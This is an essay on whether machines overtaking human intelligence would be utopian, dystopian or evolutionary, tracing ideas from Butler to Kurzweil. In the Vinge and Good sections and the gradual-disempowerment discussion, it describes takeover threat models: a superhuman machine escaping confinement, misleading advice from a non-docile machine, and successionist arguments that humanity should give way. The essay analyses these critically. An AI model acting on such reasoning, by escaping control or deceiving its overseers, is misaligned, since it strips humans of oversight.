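# Whether machine intelligence overtaking human intelligence is utopian, dystopian or an evolutionary outcome

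## What utopian, dystopian and evolutionary mean here

For more than 160 years writers have suggested that machines will eventually do most of the world's thinking, and that humans will then merge with them, lose their place to them or die out. The English writer Samuel Butler raised the idea in a letter of 1863. In 2005 the American inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that the period in which machine intelligence exceeds and absorbs human intelligence would be neither utopian nor dystopian, and he presented it as the next stage of an evolution that began with physics and chemistry. By 2026 philosophers, governments and the heads of AI companies were arguing over versions of the same idea.

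Whether machines doing most of the thinking would be utopian, dystopian or evolutionary depends on what happens to humans and on what those three words mean.

Subsumption here means the process by which most intelligence comes to be machine intelligence, whatever happens to people. Succession means the passing of humanity's leading role to machines, by any route. Subsumption could occur without succession if there were far more machine thinking than human thinking but humans still made the decisions that mattered.

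### Merger, replacement and disempowerment

In a merger, humans become part of the new intelligence. A woman with electrodes in her brain, for example, might draft a reply partly with neurons and partly with software, unable to tell where one stops and the other begins. In *the merge*, a 2017 blog post, Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, wrote that a merger could take the form of electrodes in the brain or a close friendship with a chatbot. The second is a very loose use of the word, since two friends remain two beings. Altman thought a merger was probably the best case. He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, because only one can be, and that it would be better to have everyone on one team.

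Replacement is succession in which machines take over and humans do not continue in them. Altman described this outcome when he said humanity might turn out to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the short program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and is then no longer needed. After replacement, data centres, mines and factories would repair and redesign themselves on an Earth where the last human died long ago. This could happen without violence if the birth rate stayed low enough for long enough.

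"Replacement" can also mean replacement at work, and this everyday meaning causes confusion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "replacement doctrine" for the view that AI will take over many human tasks while civilisation carries on much as before, with people still in the economy, if only as owners and consumers. The Nation (2026) reported a more recent statement in which Altman promised tools to "augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". It interpreted the statement as an attempt to calm fears about layoffs and presented it alongside the 2017 post. The two texts may not contradict each other, because the promise is about jobs and the post is a forecast about the species, which is the subject of arguments about succession.

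Disempowerment leaves humans alive but no longer deciding what happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how it could come about without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power. Machines outcompete people in labour, decision-making, art and even companionship, and institutions gradually stop depending on people. For example, a country might still hold elections but draw nearly all its revenue from taxes on AI profits. Its citizens may be comfortable, but a general strike would cause almost no loss of revenue, so the government could easily ignore the strikers' demands.

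In most older accounts of AI catastrophe, machines seize control quickly. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of the newer, gradual scenarios, observes that they assume, openly or tacitly, that AI progresses without interruption while human power declines. That assumption could fail, which would make the route less smooth than the scenarios suggest. Speed is a separate matter from the route, since machines could disempower people in a week or over a century. Amadori and colleagues group extinction and permanent disempowerment into one "extinction doctrine", which makes sense if the concern is loss of control. Judging the outcome requires separating the two, because disempowered people are still alive and their lives can go well or badly.

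### Two verdicts and an account of origins

People call an outcome, real or imagined, "utopian" if they judge it to be very good and "dystopian" if they judge it to be very bad. "Evolutionary" is a claim about how the outcome came about, so a machine future could be evolutionary and also be utopian, dystopian or neither.

An evolutionary outcome can therefore be good, as eyesight is, or bad, as the malaria parasite is for its hosts. The way machines overtake human intelligence doesn't determine whether the outcome is good or bad either. The woman with the electrodes might enjoy her new mind, but she might also find that the firm that sold her the electrodes can adjust her wishes, in which case the same merger looks like a nightmare. Disempowerment is perhaps the hardest to judge, because some people would happily give up control in exchange for health and plenty, while others would consider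 that exchange dystopian.

### Three senses of "evolution"

The word "evolution" was already ambiguous in the nineteenth century. In the *Prolegomena* to *Evolution and Ethics* (1894), the English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, a prominent defender of Darwin, wrote that in popular use the word meant gradual change from relative uniformity to relative complexity. He added that its meaning had since widened to include change in the opposite direction, and he himself applied it to planets and stars. Three senses matter for the argument about machines.

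The narrowest is natural selection: the spread of heritable traits that lead their bearers to leave more copies. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set out the conditions in a form that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce.
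3. Offspring tend to inherit their parents' success in doing so.

While all three hold, the population will change. Lewontin stressed how little this requires. Inheritance can be cultural as well as genetic, and resources need not be scarce. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster, selection is already under way. Selection can also act on molecules outside living cells. Lewontin described test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues in which an enzyme copied strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with occasional mistakes. One resulting variant resisted a substance that slows copying. With that substance in the tube, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the variant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, and with enough raw material, one original molecule would become about a thousand in 41 minutes, while one resistant molecule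 would become about one and a half million. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so the variant had no advantage.

On this account, anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits may evolve, and nothing in the three conditions rules out AI systems. But Lewontin also warned that biologists in 1970 had plenty of theory about selection on units other than the individual organism and almost no direct verification of it. Showing that a process is natural selection is much harder than seeing that it could be.

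Selection does not require a struggle for existence either. In Huxley's example, a gardener removes the competition between plants, keeps those closest to what he wants and destroys the rest. Over enough generations, this kind of selection turns wild kale into cabbage, so an outcome can be both evolved and chosen.

A looser sense of "evolution" covers any cumulative growth in complexity or capacity, such as the evolution of transport from the cart to the aeroplane. Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth* uses this sense when it ranks life in stages, with "Life 2.0" smarter than "Life 1.0" because it can design its own software, as a person does by learning French or training as a lawyer. Because the stages are defined by what each kind of life can do, a ranking of this sort can be accurate even if the latest step did not involve selection, in which competing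 variants leave unequal numbers of copies.

In the most ambitious sense of "evolutionary", the cosmos has a direction, with matter leading to life, life to brains and brains to machines. Kurzweil's scheme, which begins with physics and chemistry, belongs here. This kind of claim needs much more support than the other two, because it requires reasons to think both that the steps form one process and that the process will continue. Huxley thought that every part of the universe was working out a course of evolution, yet he insisted that evolution was "not an explanation of the cosmic process" but a general statement of its method and results. A record of past steps likewise describes what has happened and does not cause further steps.

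Calling machine succession "evolutionary" is persuasive largely because people shift between these senses. Natural selection is well-established science, growth in complexity can be shown in impressive charts, and cosmic direction makes the outcome seem destined, but evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

### Why "it evolved" does not mean "it is good"

Successionism is the view that machines replacing humanity would be good, or should not be resisted. Some people conclude this from the claim that machine succession would be evolution. The argument has a well-known gap, because even if succession would be evolution, in whichever sense, that doesn't by itself show that humans should welcome it or stand aside.

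In *Treatise of Human Nature, Book III, Part I*, David Hume complained that writers on morals start by stating what is the case, then suddenly begin stating what ought to be. He said that "ought" expresses a new relation, so writers should give a reason for introducing it. The same fault appears in the argument that more capable minds have always displaced less capable ones, machines will be more capable than humans, and therefore humans ought to give way. Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would also need a moral premise, such as that the more capable ought to prevail. Anyone who holds that premise has to defend it as a moral claim, because fossils and benchmark scores can't establish it. Facts still matter once a moral premise is in place. For example, someone who thinks suffering is bad has good reason to ask how much of it each route would bring.

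Hume describes an oak that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that eventually overtops and destroys the parent tree. The relation between the two trees is the same as when a child murders a parent, yet nobody thinks the sapling is guilty. Hume used the case to argue that morality does not consist in relations that reason can discover. One can doubt his larger theory, which bases morality on feeling, and still accept a narrower point. Machines would be humanity's offspring and would outgrow it, but that alone would not make the event a crime or a fulfilment.

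The word "natural" doesn't help either. Hume observed that if it means "not miraculous", vice and virtue are both natural; if it means "usual", heroic virtue is about as unnatural as extreme cruelty; and if it means "not artificial", no deliberate human action is natural, good or bad.

Huxley addressed the Darwinian form of the same mistake in *Evolution and Ethics*, a lecture he gave in Oxford on 18 May 1893. He criticized people who looked to the struggle for existence for moral guidance. He was willing to accept that moral feelings had evolved, but immoral feelings had evolved too, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". He traced part of the error to the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" sounds like "best" when it depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens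 and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. Fitness depended on conditions in Spiegelman's RNA experiments too, where changing the mixture was enough to create or abolish the variant's advantage.

Lewontin classed the growth of tumours as natural selection among cells, because some cell types reproduce very rapidly, compete with the normal ones and finally crowd them out. The tumour is a success if success is measured by the number of copies left.

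Huxley also said that the ethical progress of society depends on combating the cosmic process. This does not follow, because if evolution has no bearing on what is good, opposing it is not good in itself, and what evolved will sometimes be worth keeping. His separate reason was that goodness requires self-restraint and helping others, while success in the struggle for existence requires pushing them aside. How far that holds for machines is a question of fact, because it depends on what success among machines would require.

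### Why "it evolved" does not mean "nobody could have prevented it"

The other common inference is that an evolutionary outcome is inevitable. The pink bollworm, a caterpillar that feeds inside cotton bolls, is a useful case for examining this. Farmers in many countries grow "Bt cotton", which is genetically engineered to produce bacterial proteins that kill the insect. A textbook prediction would be that the insect evolves resistance. *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares what happened in the three largest cotton-producing countries.

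In India the insect evolved resistance. Researchers first found it in a strain collected in 2008, and by 2015 it was widespread, even against cotton with two toxins. In Arizona most growers followed a rule to plant some ordinary cotton as a refuge, where susceptible insects survive and mate with the rare resistant ones. Resistance to the main toxin is recessive, so the offspring of these pairs still die on Bt cotton. The insect stayed susceptible, and in 2018, after a campaign that included releasing sterile moths, the US government declared it eradicated from the country's mainland cotton areas. In China resistance had begun to rise by 2010. Farmers then began planting a cheaper hybrid seed that happened to produce about one ordinary plant in four, and susceptibility returned.

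Fabrick and colleagues found that American and Chinese strains of the insect became resistant in the laboratory through changes in the same genes as in India, so a lack of the necessary mutations does not explain why the countries differed. They conclude that management practices made the difference. This is an inference from field history, not an experimental result, and the three countries are a small sample and differ in other ways. Still, the case is enough to show that selection can be at work without the result being fixed.

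India also had a law requiring the known remedy, a refuge of at least 20% of the cotton area, but farmers did not comply. China escaped largely by luck, because the seed that prevented the problem was attractive for other reasons. So people can fail to prevent an outcome that is preventable in principle, and they can also avoid one without having chosen to.

Machine succession also differs from pest control because humans would be competitors in the process they were managing. The critic Leslie Stephen raised a similar worry about Huxley's programme within months of the lecture. Huxley had spoken of pitting the microcosm, man, against the macrocosm, and Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, feared that "the microcosm may get the worst of it". Huxley himself allowed that a garden lasts only while somebody tends it, and that no gardener could keep his apples through the return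 of an ice age. Kulveit and colleagues write that, as of 2025, nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. That is serious, but it doesn't prove that no plan could exist. Even such a proof wouldn't change the verdict, because an unavoidable outcome can still be terrible.

Any claim that machines will succeed humanity raises three questions. The first is what would happen, including by which route, how fast and driven by what. The second is whether it would be good, and for whom. The third is whether anyone could choose otherwise, given who would have to act and what they would have to give up. The answers can combine in any way. A person may consistently believe that replacement is likely, bad and preventable, or that merger with machines is unlikely, very good and beyond anyone's control.

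## Machines as humanity's heirs, from Butler to Moravec (1863–1999)

Samuel Butler was a young sheep farmer in New Zealand when he first described machines as humanity's successors. He had obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. In late 1862, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century thinking about machines and evolution, he published an anonymous dialogue in which one character defended Darwin's theory and another attacked it. He also took several positions on machines. Between 1863 and 1872, decades before the first electronic computer, he wrote that they would take humanity's leading place, that they were really parts of the human body, and that people should smash them.

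### Butler's three positions

The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* on 13 June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had followed the plants and animals, with the lever as its common ancestor and the pocket watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He thought usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection shaped living things. Watchmakers copy the designs that sell and drop the others, much as Huxley's gardener did with his plants.

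Butler wrote that people were giving machines more power every day and more ability to regulate themselves, which would be to machines what intellect had been to humans. Over the ages, he predicted, humans would become the inferior race, and their successors would feel no jealousy, greed or guilt. Humans would live under machines as horses and dogs live under humans, and would probably be better off tamed than they had been wild.

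Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed, repair and above all build them, and would be in serious trouble if humanity died out. He thought this dependence would last only until machines had reproductive organs of their own, and he noticed that people had every reason to help them develop these. About 160 years later, researchers formally tested his conjecture that dependence would lead to kindness.

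The conjecture is weaker than it looks, even before the limit applies. An egg producer depends completely on hens, which gives him a reason to keep them alive and laying, but he can do that in tiny cages. Butler was probably aware of the problem, since he also claimed, deadpan, that meat-eating had added far more to animals' happiness than it had taken away.

Butler ended the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. He argued that any claim that this was impossible would prove that humanity's servitude had already begun. That conclusion is hasty, because a country that can't give up all its machines this year may still be able to refuse new ones.

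Two years later, in *Lucubratio Ebria*, a piece in the same newspaper, Butler corrected "a previous correspondent", meaning himself. He now wrote that it was a mistake to treat machines as separate creatures and expect them to triumph over mankind, because they were extra limbs. An umbrella was an organ for keeping off rain, a notebook was where a man kept his memory, and a railway train was a giant foot that five hundred people could own at once. On this account, machines cannot take over from humanity, because their development is humanity's own growth. This is an early version of the idea that humans and machines merge, though a loose one, since people can put these limbs aside.

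Butler recognised that the rich would have more of the new mechanical limbs than the poor. A rich man, unlike a poor one, could sail from New Zealand to England whenever he liked, so Butler considered him, physically speaking, the more highly organised being. But he did not call a man with a thousand horsepower better than a man with one.

Butler returned to the subject in a novel, *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator finds a country that outlawed machinery centuries ago. In a 1901 preface, Butler recalled that he had rewritten and enlarged the 1863 letter twice before it became the novel's chapters on machines. In those chapters, an Erewhonian scholar argues for destroying machines. He points out that consciousness arose on an Earth that was once a hot ball without any, so future machines may become conscious even though present ones are dull. He fears how fast machines are changing rather than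 any existing machine.

The scholar answers the objection that machines can't reproduce by pointing out that red clover needs bumblebees to reproduce, yet nobody denies that it has a reproductive system. People could play the same role for machines. He also considers the view that there is nothing to fear, since the change will be gradual and most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price. He finds this future dishonourable. It resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025.

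The scholar won the argument. After years of debate about whether to spare a kind of mangle popular with washerwomen, the Erewhonians destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years. The civil war over machinery is said to have halved the population, and the machine-breakers fought it with the newest weapons they could devise. The ban held, so refusing machines is possible in *Erewhon*, but it is devastating, and the Erewhonians had no well-armed neighbour to worry about.

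The scholar's case for refusing depends on his horror at the idea that anything could surpass his race, which he likens to the horror he would feel at believing his remotest ancestors were not human. Readers of Darwin in 1872 knew that those ancestors were not human, so this kind of horror had been wrong about the past and is a poor guide to the future. There are better reasons for refusing, such as fear of suffering or of losing one's freedom, but Butler gave his machine-breaker this one. Butler denied that he was laughing at Darwin, and hinted that he was aiming at another author's "specious misuse of analogy". None of the three positions can safely be called his own verdict.

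### Bernal and the division of humanity

In 1929 the Irish scientist John Desmond Bernal published *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, a short book in which people deliberately turn themselves into something else. McCray (2015) recounts in *Worldly Devils* that the Daily Herald greeted it with the headline "NO MORE SEX!" Bernal began by separating "the future of desire" from "the future of fate". He warned that people who make predictions tend to see what they want in the near future and to assume that the present will continue into the distant one.

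Bernal imagined a human life in two stages. For sixty to a hundred and twenty years, a person would live in an ordinary body, free for dancing, poetry and love. Surgeons would then move the brain into a short cylinder, bathe it in fluid, supply it with blood from an artificial heart and lungs, and connect its nerves to instruments, so that the person could see through telescopes or operate distant machinery. Bernal reasoned that the brain is what counts and that a civilised worker's limbs are parasites, which consume nine-tenths of the energy in his food.

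Bernal thought that if surgeons could join a nerve to a wire, they could also join one brain to another. He expected groups of brains to become compound minds with shared memories, which would continue as old members died and new ones replaced them. Eventually engineers would replace the brain cells themselves with synthetic parts, which he thought would not interrupt consciousness. The new life would keep "none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old". He offered no argument that consciousness would survive the exchange. If it did not, the last step would replace people rather than merge them, and nobody would notice.

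Bernal guessed that scientists and those who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, would merge with machines and move into space. The rest would stay on Earth, healthy and entertained, in what might become "a human zoo" run so cleverly that its inhabitants would not realise they were in one. By the time they saw that something terrifying had happened, they could do nothing about it. He also mentioned a worse possibility, in which the new beings would reduce the number of ordinary humans until they were no longer a nuisance.

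Bernal gave this scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance". The figure was a hunch, but he did consider two obstacles. Science needed recruits and technicians from the whole population, and scientists felt loyal to ordinary people and would be shocked at the idea of abandoning them. He expected both obstacles to weaken with time.

Bernal's verdict was favourable, though not utopian. He thought most people would settle for permanent bliss if they could control their feelings, but that the man of the future would probably have discovered that happiness is not the purpose of life. The dangers would not shrink as minds grew wiser, because wiser minds would take greater risks. His verdict assumes that thought and experiment matter more than comfort or the human form, so someone who values an ordinary human life for its own sake could accept every prediction in the book and still be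 appalled by it.

### Turing and Good: machines that outgrow their designers

Real computers existed by 1951, when Alan Turing, the mathematician who had helped found computer science, gave the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on a BBC radio discussion programme. He asked listeners to assume that thinking machines were possible and consider what would follow. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore thought people should expect them to take control at some stage, in the way Butler had mentioned in *Erewhon*.

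Turing's reference to *Erewhon* is strange, because no machine takes control in the novel. He repeats the scholar's warning but omits that the Erewhonians acted on it by getting rid of their machines.

Turing did not say whether machine control would be good. He predicted great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, and told them they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. In another broadcast that year he granted that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He expected the danger within the next thousand years, if it came at all. Scholars disagree about how serious he was. Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's papers, dismissed the passages in 2004 as "comic-strip stuff". The passages do contain jokes,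 but the inference doesn't depend on them. A machine that learns faster than people and never dies will end up knowing more than they do if nothing stops it.

The statistician I. J. Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) he gave the idea the form in which most people now meet it:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
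2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs an extra assumption about how much each generation gains. Suppose the first machine's design ability is 1, the second adds 0.5, the third adds 0.25, and each later machine adds half as much as the one before. Ability will never reach 2, however many machines follow. If each machine is instead 10% better than the last, the fiftieth successor will be about 117 times as able as the first. Good's definitions don't determine which of these is closer to the truth. Sixty years later, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) wrote in *Will Humanity Be Rendered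 Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* that the explosion was still theoretical, without empirical validation.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane repeat the claim without that condition. The condition is hard to rely on because people would need advice on control most urgently if the machine weren't docile, and then they couldn't trust what it told them.

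Good was hopeful in 1965, when he opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In autobiographical notes from 1998, which James Barrat published in *Our Final Invention* (2013), he suspected that "survival" should be changed to "extinction". He now thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. His argument for an intelligence explosion hadn't changed, but he had lost confidence that the machines would be docile and that anyone could wait until they were.

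### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, offered an evolutionary precedent for machine succession, which Good's argument lacked. He took it from the Glasgow chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that the first things to evolve on Earth were clay crystals. A growing crystal copies the irregularities in the layer beneath it. When it breaks, the pieces carry the pattern elsewhere, and some patterns help a crystal grow or stay put. Cairns-Smith suggested that some clays eventually began to use carbon compounds, including relatives of DNA. In what he called a "genetic takeover", these compounds became able to copy themselves without help, and the clay was no longer needed.

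In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that a second takeover was in progress. Genes had built brains, and brains had begun to carry culture, a new kind of inheritance that people pass on by teaching and writing. Much of it had already moved into books and machines. Culture still needed people to copy and extend it, but would no longer need them once machines could design and build themselves. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, an opinion essay hostile to Moravec, quotes a 1989 article in which he calls human society the machines' "biological scaffolding", implying that machines will eventually be able to do without it.

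Cairns-Smith's theory is speculative, and chemists have not shown that clay crystals evolve in the way it requires. Moravec's argument does not depend on it, since he needed only the possibility that inherited information can move to a new carrier, and writing already shows that some of it can. The comparison with clay fails in another respect, because people have plans, friends and a fear of death, so a machine takeover raises the question of whether it would harm those it replaces.

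Moravec also expected robots of human intelligence to be common within fifty years, based on the falling price of computing. He estimated that the human retina does work equivalent to about a billion calculations per second, then multiplied by 10,000, a compromise figure for the whole brain, to get 10 trillion. Single graphics chips passed that speed in the 2010s, but speed alone did not make them minds. His figure is at best an estimate of the hardware needed, and people still had to work out what software to run on it.

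*Mind Children* argued that people need not be left behind, because they could move into machines themselves. In the operation Moravec described, the patient stays awake while a robot surgeon opens the skull and scans a thin layer of brain tissue. The surgeon writes a program that imitates the neurons in that layer and gives the patient a button that switches between tissue and program. The patient presses it repeatedly and reports any difference, and the surgeon corrects the program until the patient notices none. The surgeon then leaves the program connected, removes the layer and begins on the next. At the end the skull is empty and the patient's mind is running on a computer, ready for a new body.

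Moravec's defence was that a person is a pattern, just as a novel is a pattern and not a particular stack of paper. Bernal had assumed much the same about synthetic brain cells. But suppose the surgeon scans every layer and removes nothing. The patient goes home, and a program in the laboratory also claims to be the patient. If the hospital then destroys the original brain, most people would say that somebody has died. Removing the tissue slowly makes the loss harder to notice, but perhaps only because nobody is in a position to notice it. Moravec accepted that a copy would be as much the person as the original, but anyone who disagrees will see the operation as replacing the patient.

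Even a mind successfully transferred to a machine might not stay human for long. In his 1992 essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec argued that a human mind would be clumsy in a world of machines and would have to swap its parts for better ones until what was left was hardly human. If so, people who merged with machines would only delay their replacement.

This may be why Moravec relied on the idea of children. He thought of future machines as offspring because people would make them and teach them everything humanity had learned. Like other children, they would work for their parents for a while and then leave to make their own lives. In *Robot* (1999), he expected four generations of robots, with the intelligence of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and, by about 2040, a human. Robot companies would do all the work, taxes on them would pay for a comfortable human retirement, and the most ambitious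 machines would expand into space. He wrote that humanity should give the machines every advantage and then bow out.

Moravec thought succession would be good even if no humans survived it, which makes him a successionist. In his 1989 article he described himself as someone who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century", a line that Truthdig presents as evidence of a wish for human extinction. The line does show his mood, but he was cheerful because he believed that what is worth keeping in humanity is information, which machines could preserve better than flesh can.

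Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took up the phrase in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), answering that they will, but that they will be our children. He was more interested than Moravec in how little information might need to be transferred from a person to a machine. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had estimated that people store about two bits of lasting memory per second. At twelve hours a day for a hundred years, this comes to roughly three billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. The estimate covers what people can later recall or recognise, but leaves out the mental machinery behind traits such as impatience or a fondness for puns, so the disc would not contain a whole person.

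Minsky also thought it would be good for machines to succeed humans. He argued that humans owe their minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and have a duty to see that the effort isn't wasted. But creatures such as trilobites had no project that humans could finish, and if humans do have an obligation to them, it does not obviously require building robots.

### What children inherit and a machine need not

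Parents pass on far more than they intend. A daughter inherits a human body and much of a human temperament without anyone having to specify either. She will need air that people can breathe, and she will probably become attached to whoever feeds her. She will also be able to suffer, which her parents can tell because they are built the same way. Her family then teaches her a language and some recipes, and raises her with or without a religion.

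Moravec's mind children would inherit only what their makers managed to put into them, and he was thinking mainly of culture. Adoption shows that children need not share their parents' genes, but an adopted child is still born with human needs and feelings inherited from other humans. A machine might store every lullaby ever written and have no inclination to comfort a baby. It need not age or care whether the oxygen runs out. It might not experience anything at all, in which case it would keep humanity's records without being aware of what they contain.

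Machine heirs also differ from children in what survives the parents. When a woman dies and her daughter survives, there are still people in the world, and part of the comfort of having children is that the family and its way of life go on. If the last woman dies and a robot survives, she can take that comfort only if she sees the robot as family. Moravec did see robots that way, but calling them children gives people who disagree no reason to change their minds.

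A few thousand engineers would build the machines, so most people would not be the machines' parents. Everyone else might be delighted by their arrival, as neighbours may be by a birth, but would not owe them an inheritance.

Butler had already shown how easily the metaphor of robots as humanity's children can be reversed. In *Lucubratio Ebria*, he wrote that people are "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship", because tools made them what they are. This is about as true as calling robots the children of engineers, yet nobody has argued that people should therefore look after their tools.

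Parents cannot control an adult child, but they have a large influence on how she starts and are answerable for it. The analogy is right in this respect, and two works of the early 1990s emphasize this influence and responsibility.

### Succession without a promise that it will be good

In *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* (1991), the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin expected artificial organisms within fifty to a hundred years. They were writing for a new research field that tried to build lifelike systems in software and other media. Humans would design the first organisms, which would then reproduce and evolve into something their designers had not planned. Farmer and Belin pointed to computer viruses as a primitive case. They argued that artificial organisms might evolve much faster than animals because they could pass on what they had learned during their lives,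 which genes do not allow.

Farmer and Belin wrote that the result could be the ugliest disaster on Earth or humanity's most beautiful creation, and that people should start shaping it at once. Their verdict depends on what the organisms turn out to be like, and they did not conclude that the result would be good because it was evolution. Their advice also assumes that early choices have lasting effects on something that evolves. A breeder can make a dog gentle, but its descendants may not stay gentle if they live as strays and find their own food for a hundred generations.

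Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, was more certain that machines would overtake people, but no more certain whether that would be good. In his 1993 NASA symposium paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from a single computer, a large network, close links between people and computers, or improved human biology. He used Good's argument to explain why events would then move too fast for anyone to follow, and Kurzweil later drew on both men.

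Vinge thought nobody could prevent superhuman machine intelligence. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that banning it would only ensure that someone else got there first. He also doubted that a superhuman machine could be confined. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, one of their days would give it more than 2,700 years to plan an escape or devise helpful advice that would also free it. His paper uses general reasoning to support its claim about how governments and companies compete, but does not study technologies that countries have actually restricted.

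He did not conclude that the end of the human era would be welcome. Humanity might die out, and he could imagine worse outcomes, but it might also gain something close to immortality. He saw a problem even with that, because a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would eventually repeat itself like a loop of tape, while one that kept growing would stop being the person who had wanted to live so long. He suggested that the new era might not fit human ideas of good and evil at all, because those ideas assume separate and fairly stable minds.

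That is a reason for doubt about life long after the change, when there may be no separate people left to benefit or suffer. It is a much weaker reason for doubt about the years in between, when people can still lose their jobs, countries or lives in the ordinary sense, and the old words still describe those losses. Vinge believed people could not stop the change, but he wrote that they would be the ones to start it and could choose initial conditions that made it less hostile to them.

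## Kurzweil's claim that the outcome is neither utopian nor dystopian (1999–2024)

Ray Kurzweil drew on Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's technological singularity, but he expected humans to carry on by merging with their machines, whereas Vinge believed the human era would end. Kurzweil began as an inventor, and his inventions include a machine that reads print aloud to blind people. He thought most inventions fail because of bad timing, so around 1981 he began charting technological trends to work out what computers would be able to do by the time his own products were ready.

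On the first page of the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the Singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He writes that the epoch, "although neither utopian nor dystopian", will change the concepts people use to find meaning in life, with examples ranging from business models to death. He does not explain why the epoch is neither utopian nor dystopian, and the chapter moves on to exponential growth.

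### From *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to the six epochs

Kurzweil's first book on the subject, written in the 1980s, ended at the point where machine intelligence becomes indistinguishable from human intelligence, because he found it hard to see any further. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he tried to describe life after that point, when human and machine thinking would have blurred together. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge exchanging text messages with the computer and a person couldn't tell which was which. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview, he recalled that Stanford held a conference in response. Most of the experts there thought passing the test would take hundreds of years, and a quarter thought it would never happen.

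The 1999 book was about people and computers. In 2005 Kurzweil placed the same merger in a history of the universe, which he divided into six epochs:

1. **Physics and chemistry.** Atoms form, then molecules, and their structure holds information.
2. **Biology.** Some molecules begin to copy themselves, and DNA comes to keep a record of what has worked.
3. **Brains.** Animals detect patterns with their senses and store them in nervous systems.
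4. **Technology.** Humans, who have both abstract thought and thumbs, build devices that store and process information.
5. **The merger of human technology with human intelligence.** The Singularity begins here.
6. **The universe wakes up.** Intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter and energy so that they compute as well as physics allows.

Kurzweil argues that each epoch uses the information-processing methods of the previous one to create the next. DNA produced brains, which then produced computers. Each new method also works faster. The most advanced mammals gained about a cubic inch of brain every hundred thousand years, while computers, he estimated in 2005, were doubling in capacity every year.

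Kurzweil defines evolution as a process that creates patterns of increasing order, which is much broader than natural selection. Hydrogen atoms don't leave offspring that inherit their traits, so the first epoch doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and the step from brains to computers involved a great deal of deliberate design. The rule also describes four epochs that have happened and two that had not happened when he proposed it, and the pattern in the first four may not continue.

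### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) explains why Kurzweil expects the series to continue. The law it describes is a feedback process in which the methods from one stage become the tools for making the next, so the process speeds up. Success also attracts money, which speeds it up further. Any particular method eventually reaches its limit, as vacuum tubes did when engineers could no longer shrink them and keep the vacuum, and then a different method takes over.

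The Human Genome Project shows how useful this way of thinking can be. As Kurzweil told the story to the Council on Foreign Relations, scientists had collected 1% of the genome after seven years, and critics concluded that the job would take 700. He thought it was almost done, because the amount collected was doubling every year and 1% is only seven doublings from 100%. The project finished seven years later.

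*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book, puts the argument into equations. V is the computing power that a given sum of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, t is time, and c₁, c₂ and so on are constants.

1. V = c₁W. Computing power is proportional to knowledge.
2. dW/dt = c₂V. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power.
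3. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W.
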